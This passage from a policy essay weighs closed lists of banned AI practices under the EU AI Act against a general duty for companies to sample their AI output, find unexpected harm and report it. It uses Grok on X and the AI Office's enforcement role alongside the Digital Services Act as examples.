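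Closed lists also limit officials. A regulator that could ban anything it considered harmful might use that power against a chatbot that criticised the government, or come under pressure to spare a domestic company the government favours. Extending Article 5 requires a new law, a process that is slow by design because elected politicians have to debate each new ban in public.

Every addition to a list also has a downside. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act already overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the Omnibus was largely cosmetic and mainly gave the EU more time. Someone who agrees with her would not want the Commission to lengthen Annex III every year.

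These arguments are strong for bans but much weaker for a duty to search for unexpected harm and report it. A company under such a duty can still sell its product, so an official's mistake harms it far less. The law can therefore combine a general duty with a closed list of bans. Officials would punish companies for failing to look or for hiding what they found, and legislators would decide which products to prohibit.

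The duty still needs to specify the work, because a company can satisfy a vague duty with a few paragraphs. It could require the company to check a random sample of a new feature's output in its first week and send the results to the regulator. At X, that would have exposed the problem on the first day.

The EU now has most of what such an arrangement needs. Since July 2026 the AI Office has been solely responsible for enforcing the AI Act against companies whose AI is part of a very large platform, as Grok is part of X. It must start from the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. If those show a harm that the AI Act doesn't list, the Commission can act against the platform under the Digital Services Act while it considers whether to propose a change to the list.
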